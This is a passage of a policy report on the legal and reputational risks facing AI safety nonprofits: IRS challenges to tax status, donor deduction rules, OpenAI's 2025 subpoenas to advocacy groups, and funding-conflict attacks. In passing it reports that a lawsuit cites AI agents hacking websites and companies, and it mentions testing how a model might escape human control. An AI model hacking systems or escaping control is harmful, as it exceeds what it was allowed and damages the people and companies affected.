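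AI safety advocates disagree about whether Anthropic is an opponent. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. The second group can reasonably see Anthropic as an ally, but the four nonprofits in California sued Anthropic along with its competitors. Tobacco-control groups also disagreed about tactics, but they had no reason to hope that one cigarette company would outsell the others.

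The companies' cooperation on safety is now also a legal issue. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A cigarette company would have pleased its critics by selling fewer cigarettes, but an AI company that slows down may need its competitors to slow down too, and it can be sued for agreeing with them to do so.

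AI safety groups are less outmatched than the supporters of Colorado's tobacco tax were in 1994. In the 2026 elections, super PACs that favored AI regulation outspent those close to the industry by about $16 million, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. AI companies still have far more lobbyists, so a safety group can honestly say it is outnumbered in the Capitol, but it should be more careful about claiming to be outmatched in an election year.

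### Research and reputation

Research matters more to an AI safety group's reputation than it did to the Sierra Club's. The club published serious arguments about water and electricity, but it could also show people photographs of the Grand Canyon. AI safety groups mainly warn about disasters that have not happened. A legislator who cannot judge the technical arguments has to decide whether to trust the people making them.

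The fight over gun research is therefore a closer parallel than the Sierra Club's case. The NRA and its allies attacked that research as advocacy, and an opponent could say the same of the Center for AI Safety's research, since Hendrycks leads both the research charity and the organization that lobbies. Separate accounts would show that research money did not pay for lobbying, but the research could still be biased.

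AI safety research is less exposed to Congress in one respect, because private donors pay for much of it. Congress could end most gun research by changing one agency's budget. It has no similar way to stop a charity from studying AI with private money. Losing deductible gifts would hurt such a charity, but only to the extent that individual donors decided to give less.

These groups can also use evidence beyond their own research. The California complaint quotes the AI companies' executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites incidents in which AI agents hacked websites and companies. The Sierra Club likewise cited the head of the dam-building agency against the dams. Readers may trust an admission by the other side more than a critic's study.

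Amodei's 25 percent is an executive's guess, not a finding from an experiment that others can repeat. To tell a legislator how a particular model might escape human control, somebody has to have tested it. Many of the people best able to run such tests work for the AI companies, and some of them also give to one side's campaigns. The disclosed donors to Public First's super PACs include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He has every right to give as a private citizen, but opponents of gun research quoted Mark Rosenberg's remarks against guns to their advantage, and a public record of campaign gifts is even easier to cite.

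## Preparing for a challenge to tax status today

Today, an AI safety charity that received a letter like the Sierra Club's could eventually take the IRS to court, and most of its donors could keep deducting their gifts until the IRS announced a revocation. In 1966, the Sierra Club's donors risked losing their deductions from the day the letter arrived. But large donors still have less protection than small ones, and AI safety charities depend on large donors.

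### From complaint to final letter

Anyone can complain to the IRS about a charity. The IRS's complaint form, *Tax-Exempt Organization Complaint (Referral)* (2016), has checkboxes for excessive lobbying and for involvement in a political campaign. The IRS noted in 2008 that complaints also come from members of Congress and government agencies. It keeps complainants' identities confidential. It doesn't tell them what it did about a complaint, because the law protects tax information.

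Suppose a charity spends $2 million a year and has made the 501(h) election. It pays $40,000 for a newspaper advertisement urging readers to call their senators about an AI bill, and an opponent of the bill complains of excessive lobbying. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Examination Process Guide* describes what happens if the IRS examines the charity: its staff contact the charity, arrange an appointment and ask for information. The election lets this charity spend up to $62,500 a year on appeals to the public, so it can answer with the invoice for the advertisement and its other lobbying records. Without the election, it would have to argue about what "substantial" means, as the Sierra Club did.

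If the examiner still concludes that the charity broke the rules, the IRS sends a letter proposing revocation. The charity then has 30 calendar days to protest to the agency's Appeals office, according to one such letter in Tax Notes' *IRS Proposes Revocation of Group's Exempt Status*. A charity that doesn't respond damages its right to sue later, and the IRS says Appeals generally won't take a case once the agency has issued a final letter.

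The appeal is fairly informal. An Appeals officer and the charity meet to look for a settlement, with no sworn testimony and no recording, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Non-Profits Targeted Under New Tax Code Proposals*. If they fail to agree, the IRS issues its final letter and the charity has 90 days to go to court. For example, the IRS's *Determination Letter 202520013* (2025) revoked another organization's status on January 28 and set April 28 as the last day to petition the Tax Court.

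A charity that loses its status has to file income tax returns for the years the revocation letter covers and for later years. The IRS also notifies state officials, who have their own powers over charities. If the charity lost its status because of excessive lobbying, section 504 bars it from becoming a social-welfare organization.

### What donors may deduct at each stage

Donors may generally rely on the IRS's online list of eligible charities until the agency publicly announces a revocation. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2018) sets out this rule and its exceptions. The table shows what happens to a donor's gift if the charity eventually loses.

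| When she gives | Can she deduct the gift? |
|---|---|
| After a complaint, or during an examination | Yes, but the IRS may refuse if she was partly responsible for the conduct that cost the charity its status, or knew about it |
| After a proposed revocation | Yes, but the IRS may also refuse if she knew that revocation was imminent |
| After the final letter but before the public announcement | Yes, but the IRS may also refuse if she knew of the revocation |
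| After the announcement, while the charity's lawsuit is pending | Only the first $1,000 of her gifts in that period, and nothing if she was responsible for the conduct |
| After the announcement, if the charity does not sue in time | No |
| After the first court ruling against the charity | No |

If the charity wins, the ordinary rules apply and she can deduct the whole gift.

Read literally, the exception for donors who knew about the conduct could cover anyone who saw the advertisement before giving. The IRS would have little reason to pursue thousands of readers over small gifts, but a donor who gave $500,000 after hearing the charity's lobbying plans would be an easier target. A charity that tells newspapers about a proposed revocation may win sympathy, but it also alerts its donors that revocation may be imminent.

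A married couple shares one $1,000 limit. Suppose a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar gives $100,000 while the charity is in court. If the charity loses, she can deduct only $1,000 and must repay the $34,650 she saved on the rest. Someone who gave $90 would lose nothing. Congress has not raised the limit since 1976.

The limit doesn't apply to gifts from other charities, including private foundations. But the protection covers only the rules on deductions. Foundations worry more about the penalty taxes on their grants, so a foundation would want legal advice before continuing its support during a lawsuit.

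Donors should check the IRS's online list as well as its weekly Bulletin, because the two don't always match. In late 2021 the IRS was clearing a backlog of 77 organizations that it had removed from the list but not yet announced in the Bulletin, according to its *Public Announcement of Revocations in the IRB*.

The IRS can also reclassify a charity as a private foundation, which in practice cannot lobby, if too little of its support comes from the wider public. This is a risk for a charity with very few donors, and a single huge gift can cause it. Under the 2018 procedure, a donor isn't held responsible for the change if her gifts that year are no more than 25 percent of what everyone else gave over the previous four years. If the others gave $4 million, she could safely give up to $1 million. Donors who control the charity don't get this protection.

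Donors fare much better under these reliance rules than the Sierra Club's donors did. But much of the protection that applies before a lawsuit comes from the IRS's own procedure, which the agency could change more easily than Congress could change a statute.

### The right to sue

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1974 let the IRS revoke a charity's tax status with almost no prospect of prompt court review. Congress responded in 1976 with section 7428, according to *Contesting Adverse IRS Determinations Through Declaratory Judgment Actions*. A charity can now ask the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to rule on its status. It no longer has to sue for a refund or rely on a donor to bring a test case. In 2015 Congress gave social-welfare organizations the same right.

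The charity must first complete its appeals inside the IRS. Section 7428, as Tax Notes' *Declaratory judgments relating to status and classification of organizations under section 501(c)(3)* reproduces it, lets an organization go to court if it has asked for a ruling and waited 270 days without an answer. That mainly helps new applicants, because a charity under examination hasn't asked for a ruling and may have to wait for the IRS to finish.

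The Sierra Club could therefore have sued under section 7428 after its final ruling in August 1968, but probably not during the 26 months of uncertainty before it, when the reliance rules would have helped it more. A charity also cannot use section 7428 if it lost its status automatically for failing to file annual returns for three years.

### Earlier political use of the IRS

In 1969 the IRS set up the Special Service Staff to collect information on political activists. The unit listed about 8,000 people and 3,000 organizations, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), the record of a Senate hearing. The list included the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Library Association, the Ford Foundation and the Conservative Book Club. Being listed did not prove that an organization had been audited, but Senator Frank Church, who chaired the hearing, believed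 the aim was to punish people for their views.

Commissioner Donald Alexander abolished the unit in 1973, after learning that a memorandum suggesting the IRS concern itself with rock festivals had come from the agency's headquarters, not from an overzealous local office. He told the senators that the agency still had a duty to check whether organizations qualified for exemption. That is true, and it makes a political investigation easy to disguise as a routine one.

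The Center on Corporate Responsibility found evidence of political pressure in its IRS file. The Center, which wanted companies to take more account of pollution, job discrimination and other social problems, applied for charity status in September 1970. The IRS objected to its proxy contests, in which it sought shareholders' votes against company management. In 1972 the Center left those contests to a sister organization.

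IRS staff next drafted a favorable ruling, and by February 1973 the reviewers had unanimously approved it. The file then went to Roger Barth, the deputy chief counsel and a political appointee. He passed it to an employee in another division, who worked at home to draft a refusal of about 80 pages. The Center sued on May 2, and the IRS refused its application two weeks later.

The Center's lawyers found handwritten notes in the IRS file with the words "perhaps White House pressure." In *Center on Corporate Responsibility, Inc. v. Shultz* (1973), Judge Charles Richey of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to produce documents from the White House, the Treasury and the IRS. The government did not fully comply, so as a penalty for withholding evidence he treated political interference as established for the purposes of the case. Nobody proved at trial who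 had applied the pressure. Richey also ruled that the Center qualified as a charity whether or not there had been interference.

The Center won in December 1973. It had closed on July 31.

Social-welfare organizations have had trouble too. In May 2013 Lois Lerner, who ran the IRS's exempt-organizations division, admitted that it had treated applications from Tea Party groups unfairly. According to Hayward's *Eternal Inconsistency*, a history published by a group that opposes restrictions on political spending, a Treasury inspector general agreed and senior officials lost their jobs. In 2017 the inspector general reported that the agency had also picked out applicants by words such as "Progressive" and "Occupy." That makes a purely partisan plot less likely, but an applicant could still face months of extra questions because of its name.

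### The ban on White House requests

Since 1998 it has been a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staffs or most cabinet-level officials to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Section 7217 of the *Internal Revenue Code* (GovInfo) also covers indirect requests. An IRS employee who receives a forbidden request must report it to the Treasury's tax inspector general. Anyone who willfully makes such a request, or an employee who fails to report one, faces up to five years in prison.

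The ban has large gaps. It doesn't cover members of Congress, so if a congressman did call the Treasury about the Sierra Club in 1966, the same call would not break section 7217 today. The section would apply only if an official covered by the ban then asked the IRS for an audit. The law also exempts the Attorney General, whose department would have to prosecute any violation. A charity cannot enforce section 7217 itself, because the section provides only criminal penalties.

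Section 7217 bars the Treasury Secretary from asking the IRS to audit a particular charity. In April 2026, however, the Secretary, Scott Bessent, was also acting commissioner of the IRS, the agency that decides which charities to audit. The section does not specify how the ban applies to someone who holds both jobs.

### Threats in 2025 and 2026

On April 15, 2025, President Trump suggested on social media that Harvard University should lose its tax-exempt status. Harvard had just rejected his administration's demands to change its admissions and hiring and end its diversity programs. According to JURIST's *US watchdog sues Trump administration over alleged political targeting of Harvard*, American Oversight sued for government records that might show whether officials had made a forbidden request to the IRS. Whether a public post counts as an indirect request is debatable.

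Trump repeated the threat, but by December 19 the administration had not carried it out. *2025 Nonprofit Policy Year in Review* (Heinen, 2025) described its threats against Harvard and other nonprofits as "without any actions so far." Harvard is one of the country's largest nonprofits and can afford a long dispute. A small research charity might lose a foundation grant because of a similar threat, even if the IRS never investigated it.

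In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed a memorandum on political violence. It directed the IRS commissioner to make sure no tax-exempt organization was "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism," and to refer suspected cases to the Justice Department. The instruction names no particular taxpayer, so it probably falls outside section 7217.

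The law firm Benesch's *Policing Ideology Through the Tax Code?* points out that a president cannot change the conditions Congress set for charity status. But the IRS still applies those conditions, and judging whether a charity has taken part in a political campaign leaves room for bias. Benesch also overstates the scope of the ban in section 7217, describing it as covering every executive-branch officer except the Attorney General.

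The government can act faster against organizations it formally designates as terrorist. The tax code immediately suspends their exemption and their donors' deductions, and they cannot use section 7428 to challenge the suspension. In November 2024 the House passed a bill that would have let the Treasury Secretary impose a similar suspension on "terrorist supporting" organizations after giving them 90 days to answer the charge, but it did not become law in that Congress. Either power is unlikely to be used against AI safety charities unless somebody can link them to violence.

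Some states have tried to protect nonprofits. A 2025 California law lets an organization with a state tax exemption stay eligible for state grants and contracts even if it loses its federal tax-exempt status, and 11 state attorneys general have condemned the federal threats. Neither step would restore a donor's federal deduction.

### Complaints from outside groups

The Center to Advance Security in America, a conservative group, has asked the IRS to review the tax status of several left-leaning organizations, including the antiwar group Code Pink. Its April 2026 complaint accuses Code Pink of illegal protests, serving Chinese interests and excessive lobbying (O'Neil, 2026, *Code Pink Should Lose Tax-Exempt Status for 3 Key Reasons*).

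The lobbying charge relies on a 2019 appeal about a bill to prevent war with Iran and on events where Code Pink helped people call their elected officials, including one about a House resolution in April 2025. This is grassroots lobbying, but a charity may do some. O'Neil's examples don't show what share of Code Pink's work was grassroots lobbying. The Sierra Club raised the same objection in its own case.

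The group had also asked the IRS in October 2025 to review the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups. On April 21, 2026, a federal grand jury indicted the Law Center on 11 counts, including wire fraud and false statements to a bank. Prosecutors allege that it secretly paid more than $3 million to people associated with violent extremist groups. The Law Center has long paid informants inside such groups, and its leaders deny wrongdoing.

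Two days after the indictment, the Center to Advance Security in America's *Updated Request for Review of Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) cited it as a new reason to revoke the Law Center's tax exemption and suggested backdating the revocation. The Law Center was still a charity then, more than six months after the first request. The indictment was a separate criminal case and does not show that the IRS had acted on the complaint.

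The IRS doesn't report back to complainants, so its silence about Code Pink or the Law Center could mean that it rejected the complaints or that it is investigating them. Complainants can get publicity either way. The Center to Advance Security in America gave its Code Pink letter to a friendly news site, much as tobacco companies' allies publicized their complaints against tobacco-control programs.

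The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, filed an IRS complaint about OpenAI in 2025. An AI company or its allies could just as easily file one against an AI safety charity, and the public might not find out unless the complainant announced it.

### Records to have ready

A charity should collect its evidence as it goes, because 30 days is a short time to prepare a protest. A charity with 20 employees would need about 2,000 weekly time sheets to cover two working years, and an examiner could reasonably doubt any that were reconstructed after the IRS's letter arrived.

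| Record | What it should include | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Form 5768, the 501(h) election | A copy of the form and proof of when the charity filed it | The dollar limits apply to the charity's lobbying |
| Time sheets | Hours spent on research, direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying and work for any affiliate | How much of each salary counts as lobbying, and what the affiliate owes |
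| Cost-sharing agreement | The staff, office space and services that the organizations share, how they divide the cost, and proof of payment | The charity did not pay its affiliate's bills |
| Separate minutes | Each board's decisions and reasons, and who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest | The charity's board made its own decisions |
| Grant letters | The purpose of the grant and any restrictions, with a budget for project grants | The funder did not earmark the money for lobbying |

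The *Shultz* case shows how much such records can matter. The IRS spent six weeks auditing the Center on Corporate Responsibility and its sister organization, which shared directors, staff and office space. Even by the government's figures, the Center had contributed only $89.16 to the sister organization's benefit in the first quarter of 1973, while it spent more than $80,000 overall. Richey also noted that the two had separate registrations and bank accounts, and rejected the argument that they were one organization.

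This is encouraging for AI safety groups whose charity and lobbying arm have the same leader. But Richey was one trial judge, and the IRS file in his case was unusually suspicious. A charity that had quietly paid its affiliate's rent for three years could not expect the same result.

A donor cannot protect her deduction by giving to a listed charity on the understanding that it will pass the money to an unlisted organization. If a fundraiser emails her, "Send your gift to the charity and we will get it to the Action Fund," she could lose her deduction because of that email. The charity should keep its emails to large donors with its grant letters and check that they are consistent.

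With good records, a charity's director can also discover midyear that it has lobbied too much, rather than learn this from an examiner two years later. She then still has time to cut back, move the remaining lobbying to a social-welfare affiliate or make the 501(h) election for the current year.

Jenner & Block advise nonprofits that expect scrutiny to prepare a response plan and choose lawyers in advance, including for inquiries from Congress. The plan should name who will file the protest within 30 days and who will explain the deduction rules to large donors. It should also include a reserve of unrestricted money, since the Center on Corporate Responsibility closed more than four months before it won its case.

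## Answering attacks on funders and independence

An AI safety group can follow every tax rule and still look as if it is hiding something. Anonymous gifts that reach a super PAC through a social-welfare organization are legal, but a reporter or a rival's lawyer can make them sound sinister, and good time sheets won't help. The IRS can eventually decide whether a charity broke the tax rules, but nobody decides whether its donors' motives are honest, so accusations about motives may never go away.

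### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he sat down to dinner with his wife. A company in a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents or testimony from outsiders who may have evidence. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, which then had three full-time employees and was supporting SB 53, a California bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as well, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

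Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had filed the lawsuit to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business, and the suit had nothing to do with the bill. OpenAI responded with a claim that Musk was harassing it, and on August 12 a federal judge refused to dismiss that claim, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask outsiders about their dealings with Musk.

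At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. The Verge's report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names several, including the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute. NBC News reported the same number, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests to Encode, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of the company. Six of them concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three asked for much more:

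- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with the amount and date of each gift
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure
- all documents about SB 53

The last request would have covered Encode's private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, while the legislature was still considering the bill. Cigarette companies had used public-records requests for the same purpose in the 1990s.

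Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. Encode was not a party to the case but had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He defended the broad wording of the requests as standard, because lawyers on each side usually negotiate them down.

The nonprofits denied any connection with Musk. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and Encode refused to hand over any documents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had asked. Instead, he said, OpenAI in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

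Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the best case against Kwon's explanation. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Three of the other nonprofits, including the Midas Project and Ekō, had filed no brief in the case. All of them had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and publicly criticized Musk.

OpenAI had some basis for its suspicion. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the institute later funded Encode. That might justify asking whether any of Musk's money had reached Encode, but it doesn't justify asking for every document about a state bill.

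Some of the other supposed links were absurd. OpenAI suspected that Musk was connected to CANI, another group that opposed the restructuring, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

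### What the subpoenas cost, and what the courts decided

Encode disclosed almost nothing, but it still had to deal with lawyers during the last weeks of its campaign for SB 53. Calvin called the episode the most stressful of his professional life. He kept quiet about the details until the governor had signed the bill so that a fight with OpenAI wouldn't distract from it.

The Midas Project's more lasting problem was insurance. Johnston said that brokers refused to cover the group after news reports linked it to the lawsuit. Liability insurance pays for lawyers if somebody sues a group over what it publishes, so a small watchdog without it may have to choose its words carefully. Johnston remarked that "making them uninsurable" is another way to constrain what a group says. This is his account, and a broker's refusal doesn't show that OpenAI intended it. But the effect resembles the one the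 IRS's 1966 letter had on the Sierra Club's large donors.

No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. On August 29, 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta played in it, according to Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). One of the requests to Encode had covered the same offer. By October the period for gathering evidence had ended, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

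In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict did not settle whether the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed were working for Musk. OpenAI has since published a page, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that accuses him of coordinating with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but makes no such accusation against the nonprofits. This is only weak evidence that they were independent of Musk, but OpenAI is still arguing with him in public and would probably have mentioned it if one of them had turned out to be working for him.

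### The donors with a stake in Anthropic

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary gave a better reason for asking about the groups' funding. She wanted to know whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors." The suspicions about Musk were never confirmed, but her question is fair because some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz's fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The announcement doesn't show how much of Anthropic either man owns today.

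In September 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about the possible harms of AI (Crozier, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). "Allies" can include both shareholders, who gain if Anthropic's profits rise, and people who merely agree with its views on safety, who do not. The conflict of interest is much more serious for shareholders.

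The newspaper had earlier investigated the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI at established news organizations. NBC had told its readers that the Future of Life Institute partly funded the center. Cillian Crosson, the center's executive director, replied that the center "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors," according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. NBC's disclosure probably helped readers more than Crosson's assurance, because it let them judge the story themselves.

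Journalists can also lose track of the legal distinctions these groups rely on. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026), in the New York Post, called Public First Action a super PAC, but it is a social-welfare organization, and Anthropic's gifts came with a ban on election work. However, Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had personally given $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. A reader who knew about both the company's gifts and his might not care about the legal difference between the recipients.

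The attacks also come from the government. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to write rules for the whole country, according to Fortune (2025). Almost a year later, allies of President Trump were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism," as Curi and Caputo reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026).

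Some critics mix a reasonable question with guilt by association. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact is a reason to think METR would be lenient with an AI company. The article's better point is that Anthropic favors METR as an outside evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its models may hesitate to publish damaging findings about those models.

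### Would the donors profit from the rules?

The critics' best argument is that a donor who owns part of one AI company may profit from rules that burden its rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the Post. *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that large companies can afford to comply with tough state rules, while small ones may not be able to.

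Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing, but a company with $100 million would spend 10 percent. The larger company might welcome the rule even though it has to pay too.

The donor's incentive depends on the size of her stake. If she owns $500 million of the larger company's shares and the rule would raise their value by 1 percent, she would gain $5 million. A $1 million gift to a group lobbying for the rule would then pay for itself only if it raised the chance of the rule passing by 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one gift. If the rule would raise the shares' value by 10 percent, 2 points would be enough. This matters even if the donor is sincere, because people find it easy to believe in policies that make them richer.

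The best reply is that many of these donors worried about AI before they had anything to gain. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, seven years before Anthropic. Someone who already feared dangerous AI might invest in Anthropic because it promised to be careful, and might support regulation because of that same fear, not because of the investment.

Defenders can also point to rules that exempt small companies or would restrict Anthropic itself. Amodei answered the White House's criticism by saying he supports AI startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have applied to Anthropic. A critic could answer that the pause covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so it would have held OpenAI back while Anthropic caught up.

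The timing is good evidence that these donors didn't invent their concern to make money, but it can't show that their judgment stayed the same as their shares grew in value. Looking at what the groups do makes more sense. If a group sometimes supports rules that would cost Anthropic money and criticizes the company when it breaks a promise, its donors' investments are less worrying. If it never disagrees with Anthropic on anything important, the critics have a point.

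### Four answers and their costs

AI safety groups have several ways to answer these attacks, and each leaves critics with something to say.

| Answer | What it helps to show | What critics can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the names of large donors | The group isn't hiding who pays for it | The donors still have a stake |
| Refuse money from AI companies | No AI company pays for the group's work | Their investors and employees might |
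| Give the research charity a separate board | Lobbyists don't control the research | Both organizations depend on the same donors |
| Keep researchers out of election campaigns | The researchers aren't working for a candidate | Their charity's lobbying affiliate may be |

Publishing donors' names is the most useful first step, because the other promises are hard to check without it. A charity with a $2 million budget could name only the donors who give at least 5 percent of that, or $100,000, and state whether those donors own shares in an AI company. But if two donors who each give $150,000 refused to be named, the charity would lose 15 percent of its budget. It should adopt the policy before it accepts their money, because it would be wrong to name people after promising them privacy.

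Donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone whose company needs federal contracts might not want the White House to know that she supports a group it has attacked. Disclosure won't stop a determined opponent either. OpenAI demanded a full list of Encode's funders even though Encode's brief had included some of that information. But a group that has already published the names of its large donors can answer a reporter within minutes.

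Charities have to tell the IRS, though not the public, who their large donors are. Social-welfare organizations have not had to do this since 2020. Cohn's *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (2026) reports that the legal arm of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation sued in July 2026 to stop the IRS from collecting the names. A privacy group has also told a federal court in Washington that the requirement violates the First Amendment, according to Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*. They have some precedent, because the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the same lists in 2021.

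If they win, the IRS couldn't leak or misuse donors' names that it never received. But the charities would still have their own records, which an opponent could try to subpoena, though charities can sometimes resist. In October 2026 a court blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's attorney general to environmental groups, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). A group can oppose forced disclosure to the government and still choose to publish the names of its large donors without contradicting itself.

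Refusing company money would cost Public First Action a lot, because it got up to 40 percent of its funds from Anthropic, but it would cost most research charities much less. It is harder to decide whom the rule covers. A charity that turned away everyone who owned shares in an AI company might lose some of the people most willing to fund its work. It would be more workable to refuse gifts from AI companies and their executives, and to limit what any one investor may give. With a 10 percent limit, the $2 million charity could accept $200,000 from an investor and would survive if she withdrew.

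Leaders of AI safety groups can also give up investments that create a conflict of interest. During the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, Dan Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, after critics said he could profit from the bill. That cost him money, but it removed the conflict, which disclosure alone could not have done.

Setting up a separate board takes more time than money, because a small field has few people who know the subject and have no ties to the lobbying arm or an AI company. The board can decide what the charity studies and make sure it publishes inconvenient results. If board members choose their own successors, the board may end up fighting the lobbying arm, as the NRA's foundation did.

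Keeping researchers out of campaigns asks little of the charity, but the researchers give up an ordinary political freedom. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so a charity in San Francisco couldn't simply ban its staff from giving to candidates. It could ask the few people who testify to legislators or sign its reports to refrain voluntarily. Some would refuse, and others might prefer to work elsewhere. But the fight over gun research showed how much use opponents can make of one official's remarks.
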